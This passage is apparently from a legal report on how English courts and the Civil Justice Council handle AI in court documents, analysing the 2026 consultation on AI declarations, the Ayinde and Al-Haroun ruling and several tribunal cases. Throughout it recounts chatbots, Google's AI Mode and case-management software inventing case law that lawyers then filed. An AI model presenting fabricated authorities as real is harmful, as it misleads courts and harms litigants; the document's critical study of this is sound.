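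The objection is that lawyers routinely name their sources without giving up responsibility for them. A barrister who cites a judgment from a particular series of law reports is still answerable for the citation. The Council proposed in February that experts should identify their AI tools, and it cannot have thought that this would move responsibility for the opinion from the expert to the software. The declaration could also include a sentence stating that the lawyer remains responsible for the whole document.

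This is an argument against requiring lawyers to name the product they used. The Council could have accepted it and still required them to declare that they had used AI. The better argument against naming products is that a judge learns little from the name.

### Why evidence was different

The Council summarised its February approach as requiring declarations where AI had "been used to generate evidence on which the court is being asked to rely". A legal argument depends on its authorities and logic, which a judge can check without knowing who wrote it. But a witness statement is useful because a particular person saw or heard something. If software changes "I think he was there" to "he was there", checking legal sources will not reveal the change.

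The Bar Council said that a witness statement prepared with AI might no longer be in the witness's own words, and might contain assertions the witness would not have made unprompted. It added that unless the rules require solicitors to keep notes or recordings of their interviews, there may be nothing to compare a misleading statement with.

On experts, the Council cited *Kohls v Ellison*, an American case in which an expert used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted misinformation. It also worried that undisclosed AI use could give one side's expert an unfair advantage over the other's. It did not think experts should necessarily have to disclose using AI for research or to extract material from large collections of documents. Its view on lawyers was similar.

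The distinction between evidence and argument is sound in principle, but citations do not fit neatly under argument, because a lawyer who cites a case is asserting as fact that a court gave a certain judgment. Judges often have to take this on trust. The Council quoted the High Court's remark in *Ayinde* that judges must be able to "rely without question on the integrity" of those who appear before them, but a judge who does so will not look up the citations. A fictitious case is much easier to expose than a false memory, but someone still has to check the citation.

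In February the Council also applied the distinction inconsistently. It proposed declarations only for witness statements prepared for trial. It saw no relevant difference between statements used at an earlier stage and pleadings or skeleton arguments, and suggested that a lawyer's name on these earlier statements would be enough. The Bar Council disagreed. It argued that AI could distort a disputed fact at any stage, and saw no "principled justification" for limiting the declaration to trial statements. A judge may also make an important order, such as freezing a defendant's assets, based on written statements long before a trial.

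As Legal Futures and Carolino describe it, the October recommendation depends on whether the person is a witness of fact. Neither mentions a separate rule for trial statements. If the Council did drop that distinction, its final position is closer to the Bar Council's and separates evidence from advocacy more clearly.

### What respondents said

The consultation ran from 17 February to 14 April 2026. The Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) let people answer only the questions that interested them and choose whether their responses would be public, anonymous or confidential. According to Carolino, Birss thanked contributors for "the many responses" in his foreword to the final report, but the press accounts give neither a total nor a breakdown by type of respondent.

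In July the Council published a statement on the consultation's outcome. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) quotes the statement as reporting "a high degree of alignment across respondents" on documents such as pleadings and skeleton arguments, and as saying that professional responsibility frameworks "are considered sufficient to govern appropriate use". Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026) reported that the working group saw no current need for additional formal requirements about AI in these documents. The group supported keeping the existing position but had not yet finalised its views.

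Respondents were divided about witness statements. Many feared that AI could reshape or embellish evidence in ways that were hard to notice. But in July the working group observed that many of these concerns were not new, and it was still considering whether the existing safeguards of statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might be enough for witnesses too. By October the Council had decided that witnesses needed a declaration.

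In *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), the law firm Weightmans, which responded to the consultation, described a "strong consensus" against new requirements for legal drafting. It called this welcome news for insurers, since many of their claims teams and law firms already use AI for document review, research, chronologies and drafting. Birmingham Law Society also made a submission, *BLS Legal Tech Committee Response to CJC* (2026).

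The Bar Council publicly supported the proposal. Lawrence Akka KC, who chairs its IT panel, said that barristers already have duties not to mislead the court and to act with honesty and integrity, so they must check AI-generated material carefully "for accuracy and completeness". The reference to completeness is useful because confirming that each cited case exists does not show whether the system left out a relevant case.

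The Bar Council's support also rested partly on rules that did not yet exist. In its full response, it said it knew that the Bar Standards Board was aiming to provide specific rules on barristers' use of AI, and that it expected guidance from the regulator soon.

The Law Society's position is less clear. It had a representative in the working group, but Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Weightmans did not say in their reports of the outcome what it had asked for. They also did not name any respondent who preferred a declaration for advocacy, though some may have, since "a high degree of alignment" does not mean that everyone agreed.

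The agreement among the Bar Council, Weightmans and Birmingham Law Society is useful evidence because they know better than most people how lawyers use AI and how burdensome a new form would be. But they are all part of the profession that would have had to make the declarations, so they have an interest in avoiding them. Similar agreement among trial judges, or among litigants who had faced invented cases, would support the Council's choice more strongly.

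### What the final report kept and changed

According to Legal Futures, the October report repeated the argument based on lawyers' professional responsibility. The Council also still had doubts about requiring lawyers to name the AI tools they used. It had left that question open in February, but now rejected any general requirement.

The October report added the principle behind the witness declaration, that the court should care about the result of using AI. The working group said this about evidence, but the principle also gives a reason not to require a declaration for advocacy. If the court cares whether the citations in a skeleton argument are real, it should ask about the citations, and whether the lawyer used AI is mostly irrelevant. The same reasoning would support a certificate that the lawyer had checked them.

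Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino do not report the Council repeating its February arguments about integrated software or delay. The full text may still include them, but these accounts attribute the decision on advocacy almost entirely to professional responsibility.

The largest change was the request for a practice direction. In February the Council had proposed no further rules for written advocacy and suggested that guidance for lawyers was a matter for their professional bodies. By October it also wanted the rule committee to set out the court's approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility. This comes close to what the Bar Council had asked for when it said the courts could not be sure how well lawyers understood AI. The Civil Justice Council still trusted lawyers to take responsibility for their documents without a declaration.

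## Ayinde and Al-Haroun, the 2025 ruling on invented authorities

Relying on lawyers' existing duties makes sense only if the courts enforce them. In June 2025, eight months before the Council's interim report, the High Court explained how it would enforce them when lawyers cite cases that do not exist. Sharp (2025) gave the judgment of the two-judge court in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which dealt with two cases. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had put five invented cases into a document she drafted. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI.

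Dame Victoria Sharp, the President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson heard the cases under the court's Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 case against the Home Secretary. It comes from the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedure and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. A judge who is worried about a lawyer's conduct sends the papers to a judge responsible for such referrals. Mr Justice Linden held that role in May 2025 and passed both cases to the President, according to her order in *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (Sharp, 2025). At a Hamid hearing the lawyers have to explain their conduct, usually through barristers of their own. The hearing may take place after the underlying dispute has ended, as it did in *Ayinde*.

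### Five invented cases in a homelessness claim

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had serious kidney disease. The London Borough of Haringey decided he had no priority need for housing, and in August 2024 he brought a claim for judicial review to make the council house him while it reconsidered. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, who handled the case day to day. The law centre instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister, who was still in the supervised training period at the start of a barrister's career.

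Forey drafted and signed the grounds for the claim. Five of the cases she cited did not exist, including one she attributed to the Court of Appeal. She described what the court had supposedly decided in each. The reference number she gave for one of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, belonged to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. Some of her other authorities were genuine, including a Supreme Court decision on homelessness, but neither of the two judgments on her conduct gives the total number she cited. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to house someone during a review, although the relevant subsection provides only that it "may" do so.

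No one challenged the five cases for more than five months. A deputy High Court judge gave permission for the claim in October 2024 and ordered the council to house Ayinde. The council, which had the most reason to check the citations, was ignoring the claim and had filed no defence. In February 2025 Yisroel Greenberg, a solicitor who had recently taken over the file, wrote to the law centre that he could not find the five cases.

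Amadigwe and Sunnelah Hussain both asked Forey for copies that day. Two weeks later Greenberg wrote again, this time stating that the cases did not exist. Forey told the paralegal that she was going to meet a colleague and would send the cases shortly. She never sent them. In March she drafted a reply to the council and asked whether someone at the law centre could review it, saying that she was still learning. Amadigwe's only instruction was to change "me" to "we" and "I" to "we". The email sent to the council described the false citations as "cosmetic errors", offered to correct them before the next hearing and refused to explain them.

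Haringey council then asked for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay the costs their misconduct caused. Mr Justice Ritchie heard the application in April in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025). Forey told him that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list of what each decided, and that she had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into the grounds. He rejected this explanation because *El Gendi* did not exist, so she could not have photocopied it.

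The council's barrister suggested that Forey had used AI. Ritchie said he could not decide whether she had, because she had not given sworn evidence or faced cross-examination. But he found that she had put the cases into the document "not caring whether they existed or not", which is very close to how the Bar Standards Board defines recklessness. He could therefore find serious misconduct without knowing where the cases had come from.

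Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Ayinde had won his claim, so the council owed £13,500 towards his legal costs, but Ritchie cut this to £6,500 because of the lawyers' conduct. The reduction included two thirds of Forey's £1,500 fee for drafting and conferences. Ritchie thought at least some of the arguments she had attached to invented cases were good. The medical evidence was strong, and he asked why she had put in a fake case at all.

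At the Hamid hearing, Forey changed her account, telling the court that she had never kept paper copies and had compiled her list from websites. She could not produce the list because she had deleted it in April, which she said a senior member of her chambers had advised. She denied using AI for legal research. In a second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said that she might have searched with Google or Safari and taken account of AI-generated summaries without realising what they were. She also disclosed that she had included non-existent cases in papers for a separate claim in the county court, where the barrister who replaced her at the hearing had pointed them out.

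Sharp saw two possible explanations. Either Forey had included the fake citations deliberately, or she had used AI and her signed denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court. The court did not decide between them, so Ayinde contains no finding that anyone used AI. The court had no evidence that an AI summary had produced the five cases, but it noted the formulaic prose and the American spelling of "emphasized", which Forey spelled the English way in her letters.

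### A solicitor who relied on his client's research

The second case certainly involved AI. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. The defendants wanted the court to dismiss the claim at an early stage, and Mrs Justice Dias gave them more time to file their evidence. Al-Haroun applied to reverse her order, relying on witness statements from himself and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors (a different person from the paralegal in *Ayinde*).

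The parties agreed that Dias could decide the application without a hearing. A judicial assistant, who helps judges with research, listed 45 citations from the witness statements and correspondence. Eighteen of the cases did not exist. Many of the real ones did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the point made, and were irrelevant to the application. The assistant concluded that most of the authorities were "made up or misunderstood". One of the invented judgments was attributed to Dias herself. She dismissed the application in May 2025 and referred the case.

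Al-Haroun admitted he had produced the citations with publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources. He had trusted them completely, and he asked the court not to blame his solicitor, Abid Hussain. Hussain admitted he had used his client's research without checking it. Hussain's barrister told the court that the conduct "could not be worse", but added that another barrister had seen the documents, advised against making the application and said nothing about the authorities being fake.

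Sharp accepted that neither man had meant to mislead anyone. She observed that a deliberate attempt to deceive Dias with a judgment attributed to Dias herself "was always going to fail". But she called the solicitor's conduct a "lamentable failure" to meet a basic requirement, and found it extraordinary that a lawyer was relying on his client for legal research, rather than the other way round.

Forey, the barrister, presented the research as her own, so the court needed to know how she had done it and whether she was telling the truth. She could not give a coherent explanation. Abid Hussain, the solicitor, had done no research, and his explanation was simple, complete and damaging. The court held both responsible for what they had put before it, but what each knew, or might have known, affected how severe the sanctions could be.

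Amadigwe's position was different again, because he had relied on a barrister. The law centre did not check its barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to him that one of them might cite a case that did not exist. Ritchie thought the whole legal team, including the solicitors, had to make sure the grounds were correct. Sharp wanted the regulator to examine how Amadigwe responded once the council had warned him, and how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent to do the work. She did not include his earlier failure to look up the cases among the matters to be examined.

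### What the court expects a lawyer to check

Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. For statutes she pointed to the government's legislation website, and for judgments to the National Archives' online collection, the official Law Reports or a reputable publisher's database. The first two are free, which is partly why any lack of access to subscription services counted little in Forey's favour.

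The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research. Sharp compared this with relying on a trainee solicitor's or pupil barrister's work, or on information from an internet search. The extension is necessary because a duty that applied only to the person who typed the question would, in Abid Hussain's case, have fallen on Al-Haroun, who was not a lawyer.

It is less clear how the duty applies when several lawyers work on a document. On a strict reading, a solicitor would have to look up every case in a specialist barrister's draft if the barrister had used AI to find them. The court did not apply the duty that strictly to Amadigwe. It also left open whether the barrister who advised Al-Haroun's side should have said something about the citations. He had not put the material before the court himself, there was a dispute about exactly what he had advised, and the court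 decided not to refer him to his regulator.

The court rejected the idea that careful prompting can replace checking. Sharp did not think that two instructions recently suggested by a tax tribunal materially reduced the risk: telling an AI system not to answer if it was unsure, and asking it for the weaknesses in one's case. She also said freely available AI tools were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Newer systems are much better than those of mid-2025, but the duty to check does not depend on how often a system is wrong.

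Sharp derived the duty to check from the existing professional codes of conduct. Her list of relevant provisions was longer than the one in the Council's interim report, although the Council referred its readers to the court's fuller discussion. Her list included the duties of barristers and solicitors to provide a competent service, and the rule that solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them. Those provisions fit *Al-Haroun* better than the duty not to mislead does, because the solicitor believed that the cases were real.

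### The court's powers and how it used them

The court has a range of responses, and Sharp explained when most of them are suitable.

| Response | When it is suitable | What happened in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonition | Not enough on its own, save in exceptional circumstances | The court criticised Forey, Amadigwe and Abid Hussain, but took further action against all three |
| Costs or wasted costs order | For wasted costs, a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused unnecessary costs, and an order is just | Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each; Dias had postponed the question of costs in *Al-Haroun* |
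| Striking out the case | Sharp listed this power but gave no test for it | Not used |
| Referral to a regulator | Likely to be right whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court | Forey to the Bar Standards Board; Amadigwe and Abid Hussain to the SRA |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true, and meant the court to treat it as genuine | Forey's case met the threshold, but the court started no proceedings; Abid Hussain's did not meet it |
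| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately used false material to interfere with the administration of justice | Not used |

In making the choice, the court considers how the false material got there, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, what they did to limit the damage, how much time and money everyone else lost, the effect on the underlying case, and the need to uphold standards. Forey did badly on several of these. The false citations were already in the document when Greenberg wrote to the law centre, but the lawyers could still have withdrawn them and explained. Their evasive reply led to the application for wasted costs.

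The more serious responses depend largely on the lawyer's state of mind. Carelessness can justify a wasted costs order or a referral to a regulator, but cannot amount to contempt of court. Contempt must be proved to the criminal standard and carries up to two years in prison. The most serious offence, perverting the course of justice, carries a maximum sentence of life. Sharp knew of one barrister who had been jailed for that offence over a fake authority. He received 12 months for deliberately causing another person to put it before a court, in a case that did not involve AI.

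Striking out differs from the other responses because the client bears the loss. It would have been harsh on Ayinde, who had a strong claim and took no part in the drafting. Striking out is easier to justify against someone who conducts their own case and refuses to withdraw invented authorities. A few weeks before the ruling, the High Court struck out an appeal by a former solicitor who had done both.

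Before bringing contempt proceedings, the court asks whether someone may have committed a contempt and, if so, whether proceedings are the right response. Forey's case passed the first step because both of the court's explanations for the fake cases involved contempt. But Sharp decided against proceedings, partly because a summary hearing could not easily resolve the disputed facts and would not examine the people who had trained and supervised Forey. Forey was also extremely junior, was working in difficult circumstances, and already faced public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. The court's main concern was that lawyers understand the consequences of using AI for research without checking the results.

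Sharp added that the decision was "not a precedent" and that other lawyers risked severe sanctions. The warning was necessary because a lawyer who read only the outcome could conclude that a barrister who cited five invented cases and explained them incoherently only had to pay £2,000, lose some of her fees and face a referral. However, being named in a widely read judgment at the start of a career is itself a heavy penalty.

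The court cleared Sunnelah Hussain completely. Ritchie had quoted the March email as hers. Ayinde later gave up his right to keep communications with his lawyers confidential, and the internal messages showed that Hussain had followed instructions throughout. Kingsley Napley (2025), the law firm that represented the law centre free of charge, said on the day of the ruling that the centre and the individuals concerned had apologised fully and unconditionally. Amadigwe had already told his colleagues to check every citation a barrister supplied.

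Referral is the response that the court expects to use most often, but neither regulator appears to have published a decision about Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain after the referrals in these two cases. The clearest disciplinary result so far came in a separate case in 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that a tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used false AI-generated citations in his own defence. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) set out allegations that his authorities did not exist, had incorrect citations, were misquoted or did not support his points, and that he had failed to act with integrity.

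### Whether an AI declaration would have helped

Forey's document already met the condition that the Council proposed in February 2026, because it named the barrister professionally responsible for it. Ritchie relied on this when he rejected her explanation. Having her name on the document made it easy to decide whom to hold responsible, but it did not lead her to look up the five cases.

A declaration of AI use would probably not have exposed them either. Forey denied using AI, in a signed statement and through her barrister. If that was true, she would have had nothing to declare. If she had relied on AI summaries in search results without recognising them, she would honestly have declared nothing. And if she had knowingly used AI and was willing to hide it from the High Court, she might well have hidden it in a declaration too.

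The last of these is not certain, because people often lie only once they are in trouble. In August 2024 Forey had no accusation to answer, and if she had used a chatbot she might have declared it. The deputy judge who gave permission in October would then have had a reason to look up *El Gendi*. But the defendant council, whose lawyer eventually found the problem, was still ignoring the case, so the warning would not have reached it.

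A declaration would also have left a signed record of what Forey said about her use of AI before anyone challenged her, which would have been useful evidence of what she knew. The High Court held two hearings and received two witness statements from her, but still could not establish how the cases had got into her document. The benefit is modest, because the court was able to punish and refer her without this evidence, but it could matter where contempt depends on the lawyer's state of mind.

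A certificate that Forey had found and read every authority would have been more likely to prevent the error. Searching for *El Gendi* by its reference number would have brought up the judgment about business rates, and a few minutes on the National Archives website would have raised the same doubt about the other four. She could have signed without looking, but that would have been a specific false statement about her own conduct, which is much harder to call a minor citation error.

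In *Al-Haroun*, however, a rule requiring legal representatives to declare their own use of AI would not have revealed the problem. The client had used the AI, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, could truthfully have declared that he had used none. The rule would have needed to cover research by anyone who contributed to the document, which would have forced Hussain to ask his client where the cases came from.

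That question might have been enough. Al-Haroun was open with the court about using AI, and nothing suggests he would have hidden it from his solicitor. A competent solicitor who learned that a client had collected 45 citations using a chatbot would surely have looked some of them up. This is the better example for supporters of AI declarations, because everyone involved was careless and nobody tried to conceal anything.

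The false citations in *Al-Haroun* were also in witness statements, so a declaration for skeleton arguments and statements of case would not have applied to them. The Council's October 2026 recommendation for witnesses might have caught those in the client's statement, because he would have had to declare that AI had not generated or influenced its substantive content. He could not truthfully have done so if legal citations count as substantive content. But the Legal Futures account of the final report indicates that the solicitor's statement would have needed a declaration only if he gave it as a witness of fact. The solicitor, who had the professional duty to check the citations, would therefore probably not have had to declare anything about AI.

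A certificate that the authorities had been checked would have covered both lawyers, provided that it applied to any document citing legal authorities. Abid Hussain could not have signed it honestly without checking the authorities, which he had not done.

A solicitor and a judicial assistant each discovered the problem by searching for the cases and failing to find them, which didn't require knowing that AI had been used. The inventions in *Al-Haroun* were easy to expose because there were 18 of them and one was attributed to the judge deciding the application. *Ayinde* is more worrying because its five invented cases were plausible and appeared among real ones, and the opponent had stopped taking part.

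### Why the court thought guidance was not enough

The SRA and the Bar Standards Board had already warned lawyers about invented material in late 2023. In January 2024 the Bar Council issued detailed guidance, in which it told barristers not to take the output of language models on trust and warned that misleading the court by accident would still count as incompetent and grossly negligent. Forey, who drafted her grounds seven months later, told the court she knew AI was "not a reliable source".

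After quoting these warnings, Sharp concluded that publishing guidance "on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". She said more was needed to make lawyers follow the guidance and comply with their duties. The court sent its judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, which represents the four societies that barristers join, and invited them to urgently consider further steps.

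The court also said that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services in England and Wales understands and complies with their duties when using AI. In future Hamid hearings, the court would ask whether those leaders had taken such measures.

Forey's training helps explain the emphasis on leadership. She said she had little formal supervision in her first six months as a pupil and none in her second, when she had a very busy practice and nobody checked her written work. The director of her chambers disputed that account after the hearing. The court did not resolve the dispute, but asked the Bar Standards Board to consider whether her supervisors had followed the rules and whether chambers had given her work beyond her competence.

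Sharp did not recommend an AI declaration, a certificate of checking or any other new court rule. She described the problem as lawyers failing to comply with duties that already covered the conduct. That could equally justify leaving the rules alone and supervising lawyers better, or adding a procedural step that makes lawyers check before they file. Citing the judgment for or against declarations therefore goes further than the court did.

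### How the Council used the ruling

The Council had already agreed to set up its working group in January 2025, so the ruling did not prompt the inquiry. But by February 2026 the ruling had become the Council's main legal authority. The interim report opened with Sharp's statement that AI must be used with proper oversight and within a regulatory framework. It then used her account of lawyers' duties and the court's powers to show that citing a fictitious case already breached those duties and could be sanctioned.

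The ruling supports that part of the argument well. The court found no gap in the professional codes that would have excused Forey or Abid Hussain. It could also deal with Forey without establishing whether she had used AI, which fits the Council's later view that the result of using AI matters more than the use itself.

The interim report was more selective about the rest of the ruling. It quoted a remark about relying "without question" on lawyers' integrity, which Dias originally wrote when she referred Abid Hussain because she could not rely on what he had filed. The remark describes what the justice system needs from lawyers, but it is weaker evidence that judges can safely assume they are getting it.

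The Civil Justice Council also left out Sharp's conclusion that guidance alone was insufficient. The omission is significant because in February the Council proposed no further rules for written advocacy and said guidance was a matter for the professional bodies. Those bodies had already issued guidance, and the High Court had told them it was not working. The Council could have replied that the court wanted better supervision and had not asked for new rules, but it did not discuss the point.

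The October recommendations come closer to what the court asked for because they add a practice direction. Sharp dealt in detail with the matters the Council wants the direction to cover for lawyers, so the rule committee could take much of the text from her judgment, including the list of authoritative sources and the duty to check research done by someone else.

The Council's proposals for the profession are weaker than the court's. Sharp said leaders and regulators must act immediately to secure compliance, while the Council only asked regulators to consider joint guidance and to cover AI in training. Neither Legal Futures nor Local Government Lawyer reports any recommendation aimed at heads of chambers or managing partners. Better training might have helped Abid Hussain, who seems not to have understood the danger. Forey said she did understand it, but she described lacking a supervisor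 who read her work before it went to court.

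## Other English cases of invented citations, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early English case is *Harber v HMRC*, which the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal decided in December 2023, eighteen months before *Ayinde*. Felicity Harber, who was not a lawyer and represented herself, filed the invented authorities. She had disposed of a property without telling HMRC, the tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax, and HMRC charged her a penalty of about £3,265. She argued that her mental health, or her ignorance of the law, gave her a reasonable excuse.

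Harber gave the tribunal the names, dates and summaries of nine decisions in which taxpayers had won on similar grounds. HMRC's representative could not find any of them, and neither could the tribunal when it searched its own website and a free database of judgments. The summaries repeated the same phrases, and six of the nine used the American spelling "favor". Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had given her the cases. When the tribunal asked whether AI had produced them, she said it was possible, but she could not see that it mattered, since there must be other decisions to the same effect. She also asked how the tribunal could be sure that HMRC's cases were real, although HMRC had supplied a full copy of each one.

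The tribunal accepted that she had not known the cases were false or how to check them. It dismissed her appeal, which would have failed even if she had not cited them.

No rule for legal representatives could have applied to Harber, and the Civil Procedure Rules do not apply in the tax tribunal anyway. Even if everyone had been required to sign an AI declaration, she would have found it hard to complete because she did not know how her friend had found the cases.

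### What the Council said about litigants in person

Litigants in person, who have no lawyer, were outside the working group's remit, but the Civil Justice Council's interim report explained why they would be difficult to regulate. AI can help them put their case, so the Council thought it undesirable to discourage them from using it. The Council also considered their use of AI inevitable, and expected that many would not understand the risks or intend to mislead anyone. It added that the problem predates AI, since even the most scrupulous litigant in person can get the law wrong.

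Under the judicial guidance of October 2025, a judge who suspects that a chatbot wrote a submission from one of these litigants may ask about it, ask what checks the litigant made, and explain that the litigant is responsible for what goes before the court.

Respondents to the consultation asked for guidance on litigants in person. The final report therefore recommended that the Council and the rule committee consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures. Birss had recently suggested a strict page limit on these litigants' outlines of their case, to help judges cope with AI-drafted claims. Brett Dixon, the president of the Law Society, told the Guardian that three pages from a lawyer become "a rambling 60 pages" from a commercial AI system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

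A page limit would save judges some reading but would do little to stop invented citations, which take up only a line each. Requiring everyone to attach a copy of each judgment they cite, as HMRC did in *Harber*, would probably do more. Litigants can comply without knowing whether AI was involved, and they cannot download a judgment for an invented case.

The boundary between lawyers and litigants in person is also less clear than the Council's remit suggests. *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, by the law firm CMS, describes a High Court case in which a skeleton argument filed in March cited a false Court of Appeal decision. In November a solicitor filed an amended version for the same party, who had engaged him on a "pay-per-task" basis, but he declined to confirm or deny that he had written it. If the Council's condition about naming the responsible lawyer is firm, a solicitor in this position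 would at least have to answer.

### A barrister who used ChatGPT to check ChatGPT

Several of the most detailed rulings on lawyers who cited invented cases come from immigration proceedings. In March 2025 the barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman drafted grounds of appeal arguing that the decision against his client gave too much weight to delay. He cited a Court of Appeal case, *Y (China)*, that does not exist. The reference number he gave belongs to *YH (Iraq)*, a real judgment on a different subject. A First-tier Tribunal judge still gave permission to appeal, partly on the point about delay.

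The appeal reached the Upper Tribunal in June, two weeks after the *Ayinde* ruling. A judge asked Rahman to take the panel to the relevant paragraph of *Y (China)*. He offered two other cases instead, one a European decision from 2001 that could not have dealt with the 2004 statute in question. The panel gave him a copy of *Ayinde* and told him to consider his position over lunch. After lunch, he said that he had researched the point on ChatGPT, that the citation was correct, and that three judges, whom he named, had decided the case. When the panel told him to produce the judgment, he handed the clerk nine pages printed from the internet that referred to the fictitious case.

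Four days later Rahman wrote in a letter that he had meant to cite *YH (Iraq)*. In July he admitted that he had used ChatGPT for the grounds and during the lunch break. The Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025) describes the letter as a "less than honest attempt" to pass the matter off as a typing error. The tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board, as it had done in January over other concerns. It ruled out contempt proceedings and a police referral because he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. That reason is a little hard to reconcile with its finding that he had attempted to mislead the tribunal by relying on *Y (China)*, though his later explanations were clearly misleading.

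An AI declaration would quite likely have helped here. Rahman trusted ChatGPT enough to cite it to the panel as proof, so in March he would probably have been willing to declare that he had used it. The First-tier judge would then have had a reason to look up *Y (China)* before granting permission. The tribunal found that the false case had contributed to the decision to grant it.

Requiring Rahman to certify that he had checked his authorities might have helped less than expected, because he did check *Y (China)*, using ChatGPT. The certificate would need to say that he had checked them against an authoritative source, such as the databases that Sharp listed in *Ayinde*.

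### Two immigration firms and the duty to supervise

In November 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled on two more cases together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. The appellant's adviser, Tahir Mohammed, had cited a case called *Horleston*, using the reference number of a judgment about equal pay. When the tribunal asked him whether he had used an AI language model, he replied "unequivocally" that he had not, and blamed human error.

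Before the hearing Mohammed went through his browsing history and could find no other explanation, so he accepted that AI might have produced the case without his realising. His best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the judges tried this themselves, Google's AI described *Horleston* as a real decision. When they rephrased the question, it listed different panels of judges for the case, all of whom had sat in the Court of Appeal at the time. Mohammed had already reported himself to his regulators, so the tribunal did not refer him.

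His case is good evidence against relying on AI declarations. He would have declared that he had used no AI, apparently believing it, and the judge would have had less reason to check.

The other case concerned Fiza Munir, a Pakistani student challenging a refusal of permission to stay. The claim form named her solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, but the twenty pages of grounds named only his firm. Judge Blundell, who had also questioned Rahman, could not find four of the authorities as cited. One had the name of a case he had decided, but a different court's reference and a ruling he had never made. He had to order the firm to tell him who had written the grounds.

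Rasheed answered that a part-time trainee had drafted them from an outdated precedent, blogs and personal notes. At the hearing he described the trainee as a "very junior caseworker" and then, after some hesitation, as his brother. He said that another member of staff had signed the claim form in his name, but could not say who. He offered to show the judges a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but it had no entry for this one. He also told them that his staff had no means of using AI, although they could all use Google.

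The tribunal referred Rasheed to the SRA. It held that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own, because the supervisor also fails the junior. The tribunal said it was "neither here nor there" whether a trainee or ChatGPT had put the errors in.

Rasheed would presumably have declared that the firm had used no AI, since he thought his staff had no access to it. The Council's proposal to name the responsible lawyer would have been more useful than a declaration. Judge Blundell would not have needed to make an order, and Rasheed might have read the grounds before his name went on them.

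### What lawyers in the Upper Tribunal now have to confirm

In the same ruling, the tribunal announced a new requirement for legal representatives who complete the claim form for judicial review in its immigration and asylum chamber. They must now confirm in a statement of truth that every authority cited in the form or the documents attached to it exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the proposition it is cited for. The tribunal said it would amend other forms and directions in the same way. A lawyer who signs the statement when an authority is false should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator.

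A lawyer can confirm that citations are genuine without knowing whether AI supplied them. Mohammed would have needed to recognise an AI answer at the top of a page of search results to declare it, but he could have checked *Horleston* by typing its reference into a database, which would have brought up a judgment about equal pay. The confirmation also covers errors unrelated to AI, including any that Rasheed's brother might have copied from an old precedent. A judge or an opponent can test it by looking up the cases.

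It does not reveal an adverse decision that an AI system has left out, and litigants in person do not have to give it. A form also cannot stop someone else from signing it in the solicitor's name, which Rasheed said happened in Munir's case.

Both cases in the ruling began before the tribunal changed the form, so they do not show how well the change works. The tribunal introduced the confirmation because it had seen a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, despite the publicity for *Ayinde*. It evidently thought the confirmation would add something to existing duties. The change came three months before the Council proposed no further rules for written advocacy in the civil courts.

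### AI inside the office software

Two county court cases bear on the Council's argument that AI is becoming an indistinguishable part of ordinary legal tools. In July 2025 the solicitors' firm Gordon & Thompson applied to amend a client's Particulars of Claim against Birmingham City University and cited two cases that did not exist. The university's solicitors could not find them and asked for copies. Within four days of applying, the firm withdrew the application and filed a new one.

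The solicitor, Raphael Newton, explained that the draft came from LEAP, the case management software his firm had used for more than six years. LEAP has a research function that suggests case law. An administrator had used it to draft the document and did not know that it could invent citations. Newton was unwell and had not read the draft. The administrator then signed the statement of truth above Newton's printed name and filed the document.

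In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), in the County Court at Birmingham, Newton pointed out that thousands of other lawyers use the LEAP software and that the Law Society promotes it. Judge Charman accepted that using it was probably reasonable, but held that the fault lay in what the firm did with its output. He ordered the firm to pay the university's wasted costs. He did not refer Newton separately, because he understood that the SRA hears of every wasted costs order and he thought the firm's management was more to blame. He had the judgment published so that there would be a record if the firm did anything similar again.

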